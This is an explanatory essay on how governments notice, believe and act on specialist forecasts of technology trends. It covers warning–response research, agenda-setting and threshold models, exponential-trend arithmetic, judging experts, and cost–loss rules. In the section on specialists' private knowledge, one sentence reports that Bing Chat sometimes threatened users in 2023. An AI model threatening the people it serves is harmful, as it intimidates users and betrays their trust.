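# How policymakers attend to and act on specialist forecasts of technology trends

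## From forecast to government action: the steps and the people involved

Scientists, engineers and professional forecasters regularly predict what a technology will be able to do, what it will cost and what harm it could cause. Governments act on some of these predictions but not others. Research on why comes from political science, psychology and intelligence studies, and much of it began with forecasts of war. In early 2022 the Biden administration accepted its intelligence agencies' forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine. The French and German governments heard the same forecast from Washington but remained unconvinced, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when Russia invaded, as Ikani recounts in *Beyond the Binary* (2025).

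A specialist forecast is a prediction about a technology by people who work on it or study it closely. A warning is a forecast of harm that someone addresses to a person who could act on it. Proctor (2024), writing for the US National Intelligence University, found surprisingly little consensus among American intelligence agencies on how to define "warning". The addressee matters, though. Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, notes that many of the early warnings later writers often cite for the 1994 genocide in Rwanda turn out, on closer examination, to have lacked specificity or credibility, or not to have met the basic criteria for a warning.

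### The people involved

Policymakers are the elected and appointed officials, and their staff, who set or shape public policy. Specialists need policymakers to tell them which decisions are coming and what information would help. In *Worse, Not Better?* (2011), a study of early warning in the European Union, Brante, de Franco and colleagues argue that experts struggle to produce relevant forecasts without this guidance.

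Experts and senior officials also interpret warnings differently. Meyer (2020) observes in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* that experts follow a narrow range of good sources, judge a claim by its method and evidence, and seldom encounter warnings. Senior officials encounter them all the time, usually with a request for more spending, and are trained to look for the interest behind the claim.

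Advisers and staff stand between specialists and elected officials. They need specialists to give them a likelihood, a date and a scale, and they need to know which kinds of harm count for their superiors. Brante and colleagues list ignorance of those criteria as a recurring problem. Elected officials want options they can defend to voters. One of the most successful conflict warnings that Meyer's team found stressed that the violence would resonate with evangelical Christians at home and might hurt the government's electoral chances.

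Specialists need journalists to publicize warnings that have stalled inside institutions, and they must speak plainly to be useful sources. Coverage can change what leaders stand to gain by responding, but it often comes late. King's College London's *Improving early warning for preventive action by the European Union*, a summary of findings by Meyer's research group, describes reporters who hedged their warnings because they saw their role as objective reporting. The public mostly learns of forecasts through the press and bears the burden of precautions through taxes, prices or restrictions. Elected officials need voters to accept these burdens, and voters need a reason to do so before any harm is visible.

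### The main forms of specialist forecast

The simplest method is trend extrapolation. A forecaster takes a capability trend, meaning a measured change over time in what a technology can do or what it costs, and extends it into the future. If performance doubles every year, for example, it will reach 32 times (2⁵) its current level in five years. This gives an official a number and a date, but both assume that whatever drove the trend will continue to drive it. Brante and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Richard Betts, regard spotting the exceptions as the analyst's central difficulty, because past developments usually do continue.

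An expert survey collects answers from many people with professional knowledge of a field and reports the spread of those answers. This limits the influence of one person's unusual views but does little to correct assumptions that the whole field shares. In a poll of 905 international relations scholars just before Russia intervened in Crimea in 2014, 14 percent thought an intervention was likely.

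In a forecasting tournament, participants assign probabilities to the possible answers to questions with fixed closing dates, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. A common score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Over many questions, participants build a track record that anyone can check, and organisers can identify superforecasters, generalists who do well across many subjects. The method suits questions that close within a year or two, but is much less informative about how a technology will affect a society over twenty years.

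Scenarios omit or play down probability and describe one possible course of events in enough detail for officials to rehearse it. In 2016, British officials rehearsed a pandemic in two exercises, Alice and Cygnus, and the final reports identified clear gaps in the country's preparedness. One lesson of Cygnus concerned how government bodies share information. Ikani writes that when Covid-19 arrived, ineffective sharing of core information again undermined decisions.

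An insider warning comes from someone who works, or recently worked, at an organisation building the technology. Former employees of AI companies have given such warnings. Insiders know things that outsiders cannot check, so the listener has to judge the person as much as the claim. Insiders also risk their careers. As a parallel from diplomacy, Meyer cites Mukesh Kapila, a senior UN official who warned about Darfur on BBC radio in 2004. Employers may be the worst audience for insider warnings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some bank chiefs were not open to warnings that their most profitable products could soon become a major source of loss.

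Most of these forms can also produce a conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen if a government does or does not adopt a given policy. Imperial College London's 2020 epidemic model, for example, set out how death rates might develop under each policy then under discussion. Meyer thinks that this, as well as the model's method, explains why it resonated with ministers.

### Six steps, and where warnings stop

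Research on the "warning–response problem" divides the path from warning to action into stages. Meyer, de Franco and colleagues (2010), in *Re-casting the Warning-Response-Problem*, criticised earlier work for concentrating on better prediction and neglecting the conditions under which policymakers notice, accept, prioritise and respond to warnings. If we also separate receiving a warning from noticing it, and split the response into a proposal and its adoption, there are six steps: officials receive the forecast, notice it, believe it, give it priority, turn it into a proposal and adopt the proposal. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, add that a warning may combine claims about what is happening, why it matters to the listener and what to do. A listener can accept one of these claims and reject the others, which is partly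 why a correct warning can fail at any step.

Getting a warning to the right person is often difficult. In 2015 American intelligence agencies knew that hackers tied to Russian intelligence had entered the Democratic National Committee's network, and had correctly identified them. The FBI agent handling the case telephoned the committee's switchboard, and the operator transferred him to a general help desk. An employee who spoke to him doubted that he was an FBI agent and wrote a mild memo. The committee did not fully cooperate until June 2016, and in July WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails. A warning can also reach the right person too late to be useful, as the last-minute messages about Pearl Harbor may have done on the morning of 7 December 1941.

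Officials receive so many warnings that they may not notice a particular one. The EU's six-monthly watch-list of countries at risk of instability ran to more than 40 names. It was also politicised, because every member state had to agree to it. A government could veto a country's inclusion, and other countries ranked high for reasons unrelated to the risk. Brante and colleagues report that the organisation used informal lists instead because of both the length and the politics. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, recalls that even as a low-level member of the US National Security Council staff he never had time to read all the analyses relevant to his work. Meyer's group concluded that relationships and organisational culture mattered far more than the properties of the message, and that the most powerful warners were high-level diplomats with local expertise. Meyer, De Franco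 and Otto compared four conflicts, three states and three international organisations, so "far more" is a judgement from a few detailed cases, and nobody has measured the effect.

Whether policymakers believe a warning depends heavily on what they already think of its source. Before Russia took Crimea, the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers, Radosław Sikorski and Carl Bildt, warned their colleagues in the EU's highest foreign-policy forum, who saw them as hawks on Russia and discounted what they said. European officials similarly doubted American intelligence in 2022 because they remembered its errors over Iraq two decades earlier and its failure to anticipate the fall of Kabul a few months earlier. In Israel, Betts reports, the military command expected an attack in May 1973, and when none came, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost so much credibility that he could not sway his colleagues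 that October, when he was right. Neutrality can earn trust, but Brante and colleagues point out that listeners who know a warner's politics well can correct for them. This helps explain why ministers often trust a close political adviser over a neutral analyst.

Officials can believe a warning without working on it. The British government had ranked a major public health catastrophe in its top tier of security risks since 2010, but a parliamentary inquiry later concluded that preparation had constantly given way to short-term demands. Theories of limited attention start from the fact that an institution's agenda, the list of issues it is actively working on, has room for only a few. Early warnings are less likely to get onto the agenda because they are vague about timing. Brante and colleagues describe officials as watching "the crocodile near the canoe, not the waterfall down the river".

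Someone then has to write down what to do. A former US intelligence officer, in an opinion article for The Cipher Brief, argues that no office has the authority to turn a warning into a decision, since the analyst's job ends with the first and the policymaker's begins with the second. The European Union Institute for Security Studies' *The power and limits of data for peace* (2024) similarly identifies the lack of mechanisms for sustained preventive action as the weak spot of the EU's warning system. People who give warnings can try to fill this gap themselves. Meyer advises them to attach recommendations that officials can act on today, but his own group found that many campaigning organisations had damaged their reputation for analysis with proposals that officials thought unrealistic. Keeping to what seems realistic can also leave options unexamined. British officials at first found a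 lockdown inconceivable, so they did not consider one in any depth early on.

Governments can fail to act on a forecast for reasons that have little to do with the forecast itself. Brante and colleagues note that the best moment to use a policy instrument often comes before politicians can muster support for it. Israeli leaders in 1973 feared that mobilising the army would damage the economy and might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. Officials also have an incentive not to act, according to The Cipher Brief's contributor, because an official who acts on a false alarm suffers visible, personal consequences, while the blame for ignoring a real one spreads across an institution.

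Researchers disagree about which step is the main source of failure. Betts attributes major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and he doubts that any reorganisation can prevent this. Meyer's group thinks scholars overestimate how many real warnings there are, and calls the usual complaint about missing political will simplistic and, for Rwanda, plain wrong. Their choice of cases may explain part of this disagreement. Betts drew largely on states that faced attack and had big intelligence services responsible for warning them, whereas far fewer outside observers had that job in Rwanda in 1994.

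Some obstacles to getting useful warnings are probably specific to new technologies. In *Don't let early warnings on innovation arrive too late*, Sutcliffe (2014) points out that products are often in use before regulators understand them, and that companies are reluctant to share the relevant knowledge, much of which they hold. She also expects useful warnings to come from people whose opinions governments do not value, and has no easy way to tell these people from cranks. Governments also want the investment that new technologies bring, which gives officials a reason to doubt bad news at every later step.

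### Accurate, heeded, wise

Ikani counts the American warning of 2022 as a success because the administration received it, accepted it and considered what to do, even though the invasion went ahead. The former officer writing in The Cipher Brief uses the same episode as a leading example of failure, because governments imposed the heaviest sanctions and greatly increased lethal aid only after Russian forces had crossed the border. The two hardly disagree about the facts, but Ikani asks whether leaders heeded the forecast, while the former officer asks whether they did enough about it, which assumes that stronger measures beforehand would have been better. Whether the forecast was accurate is a third question, and people who discuss warnings routinely fail to separate the three.

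The World Health Organization correctly judged how far the 2009 swine flu would spread, but did not recognise and communicate early enough that it was no more lethal than ordinary flu. Governments heeded the forecast, and many over-reacted. Meyer suggests that memories of this over-reaction were one reason why European officials underestimated the coronavirus in 2020.

A rule, like a forecast, can lead officials to overreact. After an Icelandic volcano erupted in April 2010, aviation authorities applied long-standing guidance to avoid ash at any concentration. Daily flights fell by more than 80 percent within three days, costing the industry over $1.7 billion, before regulators changed how they measured the ash and began to reopen the airspace. Meyer therefore judges responses by their timing and proportion as well as by the threat assessment behind them, and insists on asking what officials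 could have known at the time. In hindsight, a disaster looks more foreseeable than it was, and a precaution against a harm that never came looks foolish even when the odds had justified it.

A forecaster's record of accuracy can also mislead. Betts retells the story of a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and boasted of having been wrong only twice. Conversely, a good warning can look false if analysts predict an attack and the attacker calls it off because surprise is gone. In principle, a conditional forecast avoids this confusion by stating what will happen if nobody acts, but once somebody acts, nobody can observe the outcome it described.

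No single kind of evidence covers all three questions. Forecasting records test accuracy by comparing dated predictions with events, but they contain nothing about governments. Counts of hearings, speeches and bills can show whether legislators noticed an issue and gave it priority, but a committee may hold a hearing on a forecast that none of its members believes. Surveys and interviews provide more direct evidence of belief, though they rely on officials' descriptions of their own motives. Experiments on policymakers can isolate the effect of one feature of a message, but usually only on stated opinions, with little at stake. Case histories follow a warning through to adoption, though researchers tend to choose cases that ended in disaster. Judging whether a response was wise requires all of this evidence and also theory, because the response must be compared with what would have happened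 had the government done something else.

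## Theories of how governments divide their attention

### Why attention is scarce

A government can deal with thousands of matters at once because it divides them among ministries, agencies and committees, but its leaders cannot attend to that many themselves. In a set of lecture slides, the political scientist Frank Baumgartner lists what stays scarce however large the state grows: a prime minister's time, space on the front page, room in party platforms, and public concern. Most policies therefore continue unchanged while leaders attend to more urgent matters, though any policy may occasionally become a crisis.

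The individual mind has the same bottleneck. Herbert Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, described the central nervous system as a serial processor that pursues one goal at a time, although the organism has many needs and lives in an unpredictable world. Something urgent must therefore be able to interrupt it, and Simon argued that emotion makes this possible. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, likewise hold that emotion governs which problems get attention in politics. A forecast is usually a number and a date, which does little to provoke the emotion that would interrupt a policymaker.

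In a 1971 talk, Simon said that a wealth of information "creates a poverty of attention", because reading takes up the reader's time. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) reproduces his story of a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening. The office replaced them with much faster printers, apparently without considering whether the foreign minister could read any faster. Jones and Baumgartner think Washington has a permanent glut of information. An interest group or agency that withholds information leaves policymakers to rely on a competitor's, and Congress has set up several offices mainly to produce reports. Specialists who offer forecasts add to this supply.

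### Cycles and windows

Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, divided public attention to a domestic problem into five stages. In the pre-problem stage, some experts or interest groups are alarmed about a bad condition, but the public has hardly noticed it. In the second stage, alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, dramatic events such as the American riots of 1965 to 1967 draw attention to the problem, and people want it solved and believe that it can be. In the third, they realise how much solving it would require, including sacrifices by people who benefit from the existing arrangements. In the fourth, interest gradually declines as the public becomes discouraged or bored and another issue enters the second stage. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets only occasional bursts of interest, but the agencies and programmes founded during the enthusiasm remain.

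Most specialist forecasts of technology belong to Downs's pre-problem stage. Downs thought conditions were usually far worse at that stage than by the time the public took an interest, as with poverty and racism in the United States. For a technology that is still improving, the harm is more likely to be small when specialists first worry about it and to grow before others notice.

Downs based his issue-attention cycle on his own impressions of the environmental movement. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982, counting each time the government founded, replaced or abolished one. They found that activity did peak, at different times in different fields. Of the changes to energy organisations, 4 percent came in the 1960s and 54 percent in the 1970s. Peaks in activity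 came during or just after peaks in public concern.

However, activity did not fall back to its starting level. In five fields, including defence and welfare, Peters and Hogwood calculated that it was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before. This comparison overstates the increase, because their first decade covers less than seven years and their last covers twelve and a half. Per year, there was less activity in transportation after its peak than before, but still clearly more in defence and welfare. A short burst of attention can therefore have a lasting effect if it leaves behind an agency with its own staff, budget and clients.

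John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* explains why some bursts of attention produce laws and others produce nothing, which Downs's cycle does not. Kingdon describes three largely independent "streams" of activity, which Signé (2026) summarises in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should fix, often after a focusing event (a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem specialists already know about). In the policy stream, analysts, academics and officials develop proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and shifts in the public mood. A policy window is the brief period when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a political motive are all present. "Policy entrepreneurs", who may be lobbyists or researchers, try to join the three while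 the window is open.

On this account, an accurate forecast supplies only the problem. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that someone must also have a solution ready, because attention often moves to another problem before officials can consider options from scratch. They add that many windows of opportunity open, but most close before anyone can use them.

Later scholars divided the policy window in two. In a 2015 version by Herweg and colleagues, an agenda window produces a proposal, and a separate decision window determines whether it becomes law. That outcome depends on factors such as veto powers and party numbers. Øvald argued in 2024 that the agenda window produces only a commitment to act, so bargaining over the content comes later. In both versions, leaders can agree that action is needed long before any policy takes effect.

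### Thresholds and large corrections

Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner call their theory "disproportionate information processing". *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) begins with an imaginary government that processes information proportionately. Its officials watch many indicators, weight each by its relevance and reliability, and adjust policy in line with the total. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent influences tends towards a bell curve as long as none dominates. This government's policy changes would therefore form a bell curve, even if wars and financial crises made individual indicators jump about.

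Officials tend to focus on one indicator and neglect the others until they cannot ignore them. Before the press published photographs of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, American policymakers had plenty of information about problems there but treated it as irrelevant. Political institutions slow the response further, because a new policy needs the agreement of several bodies, and opponents can use any of them to block it.

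In the model, a signal arrives in each period, and the government responds fully only if the signal is above a threshold. Leaving out a constant that scales the response, the rule is:

- R = S if S is greater than C
- R = λS if it is not

R is the response, C is the threshold, and S is the new signal plus whatever remains unanswered from earlier periods. The parameter λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the government responds when S is below the threshold. Suppose that λ is 0, C is 3 and a signal of 1 arrives every year. The government does nothing for three years. In the fourth year the total reaches 4 and policy changes by 4, whereas a proportionate government would have changed policy by 1 each year.

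If the signals vary, in most years they fall below the threshold and produce little or no change, while in a few years the accumulated backlog leads to a large one. The result is many tiny changes, a few huge ones and fewer moderate ones than a bell curve would have. Statisticians measure this with kurtosis, which rises with the share of variation that comes from extreme values and equals 3 for a bell curve. Jones and Baumgartner ran the model for a million periods with bell-curve signals, a threshold of 3 and λ at 0.4. The responses had a kurtosis of 371, compared with 3 for the signals.

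Jones and Baumgartner compared the simulation's results with yearly changes in US federal budget authority from 1947 to 2003, adjusted for inflation and split into about 60 spending categories. The typical programme grew by about 4 percent a year. Far more of the changes were close to the centre of the distribution than a bell curve would predict, and some increases were enormous. The real budgets had an even sharper peak and fatter tails than the simulation. Jones and Baumgartner attributed this difference to factors they had left out of the simulation, mainly the tendency of attention to attract more attention once an issue takes off. Other researchers have found the same shape in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and the spending of Texas school districts.

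This evidence rules out the idea that governments make only small random adjustments, but it does not prove that a threshold is at work. Pooling stable programmes with volatile ones also produces fat tails. If changes in half the categories followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and changes in the other half followed one with the same average but a standard deviation of 30, the pooled changes would have a kurtosis of about 5.7. Long single series partly avoid this problem. Baumgartner's slides give a kurtosis of 40 for yearly changes in total domestic spending between 1800 and 1988, and 66 for defence. But a war is a good reason to let one indicator dominate the defence budget, and Jones and Baumgartner accept that sudden shifts of attention can sometimes match the severity of events.

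The size of a correction may also have little to do with the problem. Baumgartner gives the example of a member of Congress who proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by $1.5 billion after a scandal over pornography at the agency. Baumgartner asks why the figure was in billions rather than millions.

### A trend that doubles every six months

When a trend is exponential, waiting for it to cross a threshold delays action more than it seems to. Suppose that a capability trend starts at a level of 1 and doubles every six months, and that a government pays no attention until the trend reaches 16. That takes four doublings, so attention starts at month 24. Officials then need 18 months to draft a measure, bargain over it and put it into effect. The measure takes effect at month 42, after three more doublings, when the trend has reached 128, eight times the level that first drew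 attention.

The multiple is 2 to the power of the delay divided by the doubling time, here 2^(18/6) = 8, and does not depend on the threshold. A more alert government that noticed the trend at 8 would act at month 36, with the trend at 64, still eight times its threshold. Keeping the threshold at 16 but halving the delay to nine months would help a little more, since the government would act at month 33, with the trend at about 45. If the trend had instead risen in a straight line from 1 to 16 over the first 24 months and continued at that rate, it would have reached only about 27 by month 42.

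To have a measure in force by the time the trend reaches 16, officials would have to start work at month 6, when the trend is at 2. People outside the field can see very little at that point, so the case for acting depends almost entirely on the forecast that the doubling will continue. Officials who wait until month 24 have better evidence, but a measure designed for the conditions they see then will be eight times too small when it takes effect.

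### What to expect for emerging technologies

According to Signé, Thomas Birkland found in 1998 that whether a focusing event opens a policy window depends on existing public interest, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. An emerging technology may lack all three. The people it will harm in five years do not yet know they will be harmed, so they have no organisation to represent them.

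The people who will profit from a new technology are better organised. Developers, manufacturers and suppliers share an interest in promoting it, and the largest firms can work in all of Kingdon's streams at once. Signé reports an account by Khanal and colleagues (2025) in which big technology companies draw attention to some issues over others, present their own platforms as solutions, and fund lobbying and research. The theories therefore suggest that governments will first promote a new technology and may turn to its dangers later and quite suddenly. Jones and Baumgartner give the example of nuclear power, which Americans associated with progress in the 1950s and with environmental danger, workplace safety and the spread of weapons by the 1960s. Specialists often know about such drawbacks long before those drawbacks influence the debate.

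Legislators may also take their cues from people who have little reason to raise a technical subject early. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a New York University study of 122 million tweets, found that US state legislators take cues from their constituents and members of Congress, while presidents and the national media have no substantial effect. The kind of concern also seems to matter. Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff in which public attention to AI on social media led policymakers' attention when it was about economics, but not ethics.

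The lack of a settled committee can both help and hinder people who bring warnings to government. *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change* (Fernández-i-Marín, 2019) describes how a stable network of politicians, bureaucrats and interest groups usually controls the agenda in an established field. Such a network can shut out unwelcome warnings, but it also gives people someone to take a warning to. Peters and Hogwood point out that a new issue must first be shown to be the government's business at all, whereas an old one already has an agency and clients who may have a right to be consulted.

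An advocate for a new issue can, however, try one committee after another, which political scientists call "venue shopping". Jones and Baumgartner found that overlapping committees in Congress broke up monopolies on information and increased its supply. They also think that information from many separate sources is harder to prioritize. This suggests that a new technology will get plenty of discussion across many committees before anyone takes responsibility for a bill, and researchers can test this by counting hearings. When an opportunity to act does come, few people will have had a reason to draft detailed rules for products that were barely in use. Officials will probably use proposals written for older problems or proposals from industry.

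### Predicting dates, and the case for responding slowly

These theories are much better at explaining a jump in policy after it has happened than at predicting when the next one will come. Jones and Baumgartner acknowledge that the threshold for action moves. The same signal may lead to action when few issues compete for time and fail when the agenda is crowded, and the outcome also depends on how many groups have mobilised. To predict the date of a technology law, a forecaster would need to predict wars, scandals and elections as well as the technology. *Policy Punctuations*, a draft chapter on Baumgartner's website, describes trying to predict particular events and responses as probably futile.

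Kingdon's framework is harder still to test, because almost any successful law looks in retrospect like a meeting of problem, proposal and politics. Cairney and Zahariadis tried to make it testable with five propositions and measurable indicators, such as sudden changes in social statistics and the strength of organised opposition. Some of their other indicators, such as a proposal's fit with the national mood, are much easier to judge after the vote. According to *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, a review of the framework's influence, most empirical applications engage only superficially with wider policy theory.

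Jones and Baumgartner predict that if friction causes the lurches, changes should be more uneven at the later stages of policymaking, where a decision needs more people's agreement. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, found this pattern in the United States, Belgium and Denmark, three countries with quite different institutions. This is better evidence than the shape of one country's budget. Nobody has measured the threshold itself, though, and Baumgartner's slides still list the direct measurement of decision costs as an open problem. In the slides, later versions of the model are fitted to American and French budgets by adding more thresholds, which makes a close fit weaker evidence because the model has more parts to adjust.

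The theories also leave open whether a slow response is a bad one. In the threshold model, unanswered signals can cancel out. Two signals of 1 followed by one of −2 leave no backlog, while a government that responded to each would have changed course twice and then reversed itself. If the signals were pure noise that followed a bell curve, a threshold of one standard deviation would let through about a third of them, and a threshold of three standard deviations about 3 in 1,000, ignoring any backlog. Jones and Baumgartner note that the designers of American national institutions meant them to impede overreaction, but also cite the invasion of Iraq as an overreaction to vague signals about weapons.

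The political scientist Karl Deutsch replied to Simon's 1971 talk by arguing that governments should be slow to act when information is inconclusive. Caulfield reports that Deutsch considered population growth a more pressing issue than climate change, because the effects of overpopulation were well established and climate science was murky. He was following the evidence as he saw it, but a government that waits for strong evidence will also be slow to act on correct warnings that don't yet have it.

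This defence justifies a threshold better than it justifies the delay that follows. In the worked example, officials who wait while the trend rises from 2 to 16 see three more doublings, which is evidence that the trend is not a blip. How much evidence they should demand depends on what a precaution costs compared with the loss it would prevent. The trend doubles three more times in the 18 months after attention starts, but this delay filters out false alarms only if officials use it to check the forecast. Some of that time goes to reaching agreement and improving the drafting. Governments could save much of the rest by preparing proposals before a window opens, while keeping the threshold and its protection against false alarms.

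## Theories of when specialists know better, and when their warnings should move a government

To decide how high to set a threshold for action, officials need to know how much better specialists understand a technology's future than other people do, and how much harm would result from acting unnecessarily or failing to act when needed.

### Why a small community may know better

Political scientists call a group of specialists who advise governments an epistemic community. Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined it as a network of professionals who are widely recognised as competent in a field and can speak with authority on what policymakers need to know. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Officials who cannot follow a process themselves, such as damage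 to the ozone layer, turn to these specialists to interpret it. Members who gain posts in ministries or international secretariats can build their views into the institution.

Haas was explaining influence, and a group can be influential without being right. One of his footnotes cites work on the "cult of the offensive", the faith in attacking first that European military planners shared before the First World War. A study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, in the same journal issue, found that experts' agreement prevailed only in areas away from political conflict. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observes that most later research looked only at scientists and examined single cases, so it is a weak basis for general claims about when such groups succeed.

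One reason to expect a small community to forecast its own field well is that its members know things nobody has published. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that developers made the code and methods behind most leading AI systems broadly available before 2020, but have since become more selective. When Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its cause. Practitioners also have tacit knowledge, which they can use but struggle to write down, such as a sense of which laboratory results will hold up elsewhere.

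Developers also see data early. If a capability doubles every six months, someone who sees test results six months before the public is one doubling ahead. Years spent on one subject help too. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, defines an expert as someone with many true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. Forecasting requires that skill, and an official who covers a dozen subjects has little chance to develop it in any of them.

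People in a small group can reach a conclusion that would embarrass them elsewhere. Casper and colleagues quote a history of early research on global warming and the ozone hole, in which scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and this prompted people to look for it. If those scientists had waited until the idea sounded respectable to outsiders, the search would have started later.

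### Why it may not

A field that tolerates odd conclusions can attract people who already hold them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among colleagues who reinforce that belief. They also write that giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community.

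Self-selection can greatly raise the share of specialists who think a technology is dangerous. Imagine 1,000 young researchers, of whom 100 believe this. If 45 percent of the believers and 5 percent of the others go on to study the technology's dangers, the new field will have 45 believers and 45 sceptics. Half the specialists will then think the technology is dangerous, compared with a tenth of the original group, although nobody has learned anything. The believers may still be right, since people also join a field because they have seen good evidence, but a poll of the field cannot show whether that is why they joined.

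Shared assumptions are hard to dislodge. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change one another's minds, with money for those who succeeded, but few changed their views. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. The second claim is strong, and researchers can test it against forecasting records.

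Specialists may also have money and status at stake. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap may be because companies chose to fund studies of drugs they expected to do well. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, because a novice who asks for a second opinion will get one with the same bias. For example, researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for funding may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders.

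Specialists' knowledge also covers only part of what they forecast. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, discusses "epistemic trespassing", in which experts make confident judgements about fields other than their own. Specialists risk doing this when they forecast harm from a technology. Suppose an engineer gives a 90 percent chance that a product will work, a 50 percent chance that firms will then adopt it widely, and a 40 percent chance that regulators will then fail to prevent the harm. The chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18 percent. If the true chance of wide adoption is 20 percent, the chance of harm falls to about 7 percent, even though the engineer was right about the product. An economist or a former regulator might have estimated the chances of adoption and regulatory failure better.

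In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) described how uncertainty about a technology first falls and then rises with distance from it, a pattern he had earlier set out in research on nuclear missile guidance. The people who produce knowledge about the technology are fairly uncertain about it, because they know how they arrived at it. Uncertainty is lowest, forming the trough, among people who are committed to the technology but only use it. It is highest among outsiders who distrust the institutions behind the technology or prefer a rival one. A minister briefed by programme managers and enthusiastic customers is therefore probably hearing from the most confident people.

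*Seductive Simulations?* (Lahsen, 2005) found that climate modellers were sometimes worse than some users at identifying their models' shortcomings. Lahsen observed and interviewed modellers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them, to test the implication of MacKenzie's account that a technology's producers are the best judges of it. Producers and users were also hard to separate, because people at several sites had built each model. Officials who want to know a technology's weaknesses should therefore question experienced users as well as its builders.

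### How an outsider can choose between experts

Policymakers usually hear from specialists who disagree. Omaar (2023), an analyst at the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, told a US Senate forum on AI that some experts warn of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work), others dismiss the risk, and policymakers cannot know which group is right.

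Goldman asks how a novice could still have good reason to trust one expert over another, and lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's
- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Levy thinks people do use these criteria, but doubts that they can help someone who has no idea whom to trust. A well-prepared lobbyist may answer objections more smoothly than a scientist. Agreement means little unless the experts reached their views partly independently, and an outsider cannot easily judge how much scientists in a given field should rely on one another. For Levy, the criteria only extend trust that a person already has to new sources, so a minister who starts by trusting a good chief scientist will probably choose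 well, but one who starts by trusting a crank will use them to pick other unreliable advisers.

Goldman suggests that track records may be the best of the five, and Levy's objection only partly applies to them. Few people can calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. A novice can therefore check an expert's past predictions without understanding how the expert made them. Forecasts of what a technology will be able to do often look only a few years ahead, so officials can test them this way. Forecasts of catastrophe are much harder to test, and someone with a good record of forecasting capabilities may have no special insight into how governments or companies will respond.

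### When a warning justifies a precaution

Even a good forecaster is sometimes wrong, so officials need a rule for acting on a warning that may be false. Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss it would prevent, and p the probability that the loss will happen if nobody acts. Acting costs C for certain, while waiting costs pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when pL is greater than C, or:

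p > C/L

The cost–loss ratio (C/L) is the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $10 billion, the ratio is 0.1, and the government should act when the probability of the loss is above 10 percent. If the precaution costs $3 billion, the probability has to be above 30 percent.

To see how much a warning should raise the probability of danger, suppose that 100 of 2,000 possible dangers, or 5 percent, are real. A warner who catches 80 percent of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 20 percent of safe cases will give 80 correct warnings and 380 false ones. After a warning, the probability that the danger is real is 80/460, or about 17 percent. A more careful warner who catches as many real dangers but raises false alarms in only 5 percent of safe cases will give 95 false warnings, so the probability after a warning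 is 80/175, or about 46 percent.

| What officials know | Probability of danger | Cost–loss ratio 0.1 | Cost–loss ratio 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 5% | Wait | Wait |
| Warning, with false alarms in 20% of safe cases | 17% | Act | Wait |
| Warning, with false alarms in 5% of safe cases | 46% | Act | Act |

Two governments can therefore believe the same warning to the same degree and rightly respond differently. If each loss is 10 units and each precaution costs 1, acting on all of the first warner's 460 warnings costs 460 units, and the 20 dangers the warner misses add 200 in losses. The total of 660 is less than the 1,000 units that would be lost if the government never acted. If each precaution costs 3 units, the total rises to 1,580, and the government would do better to ignore this warner.

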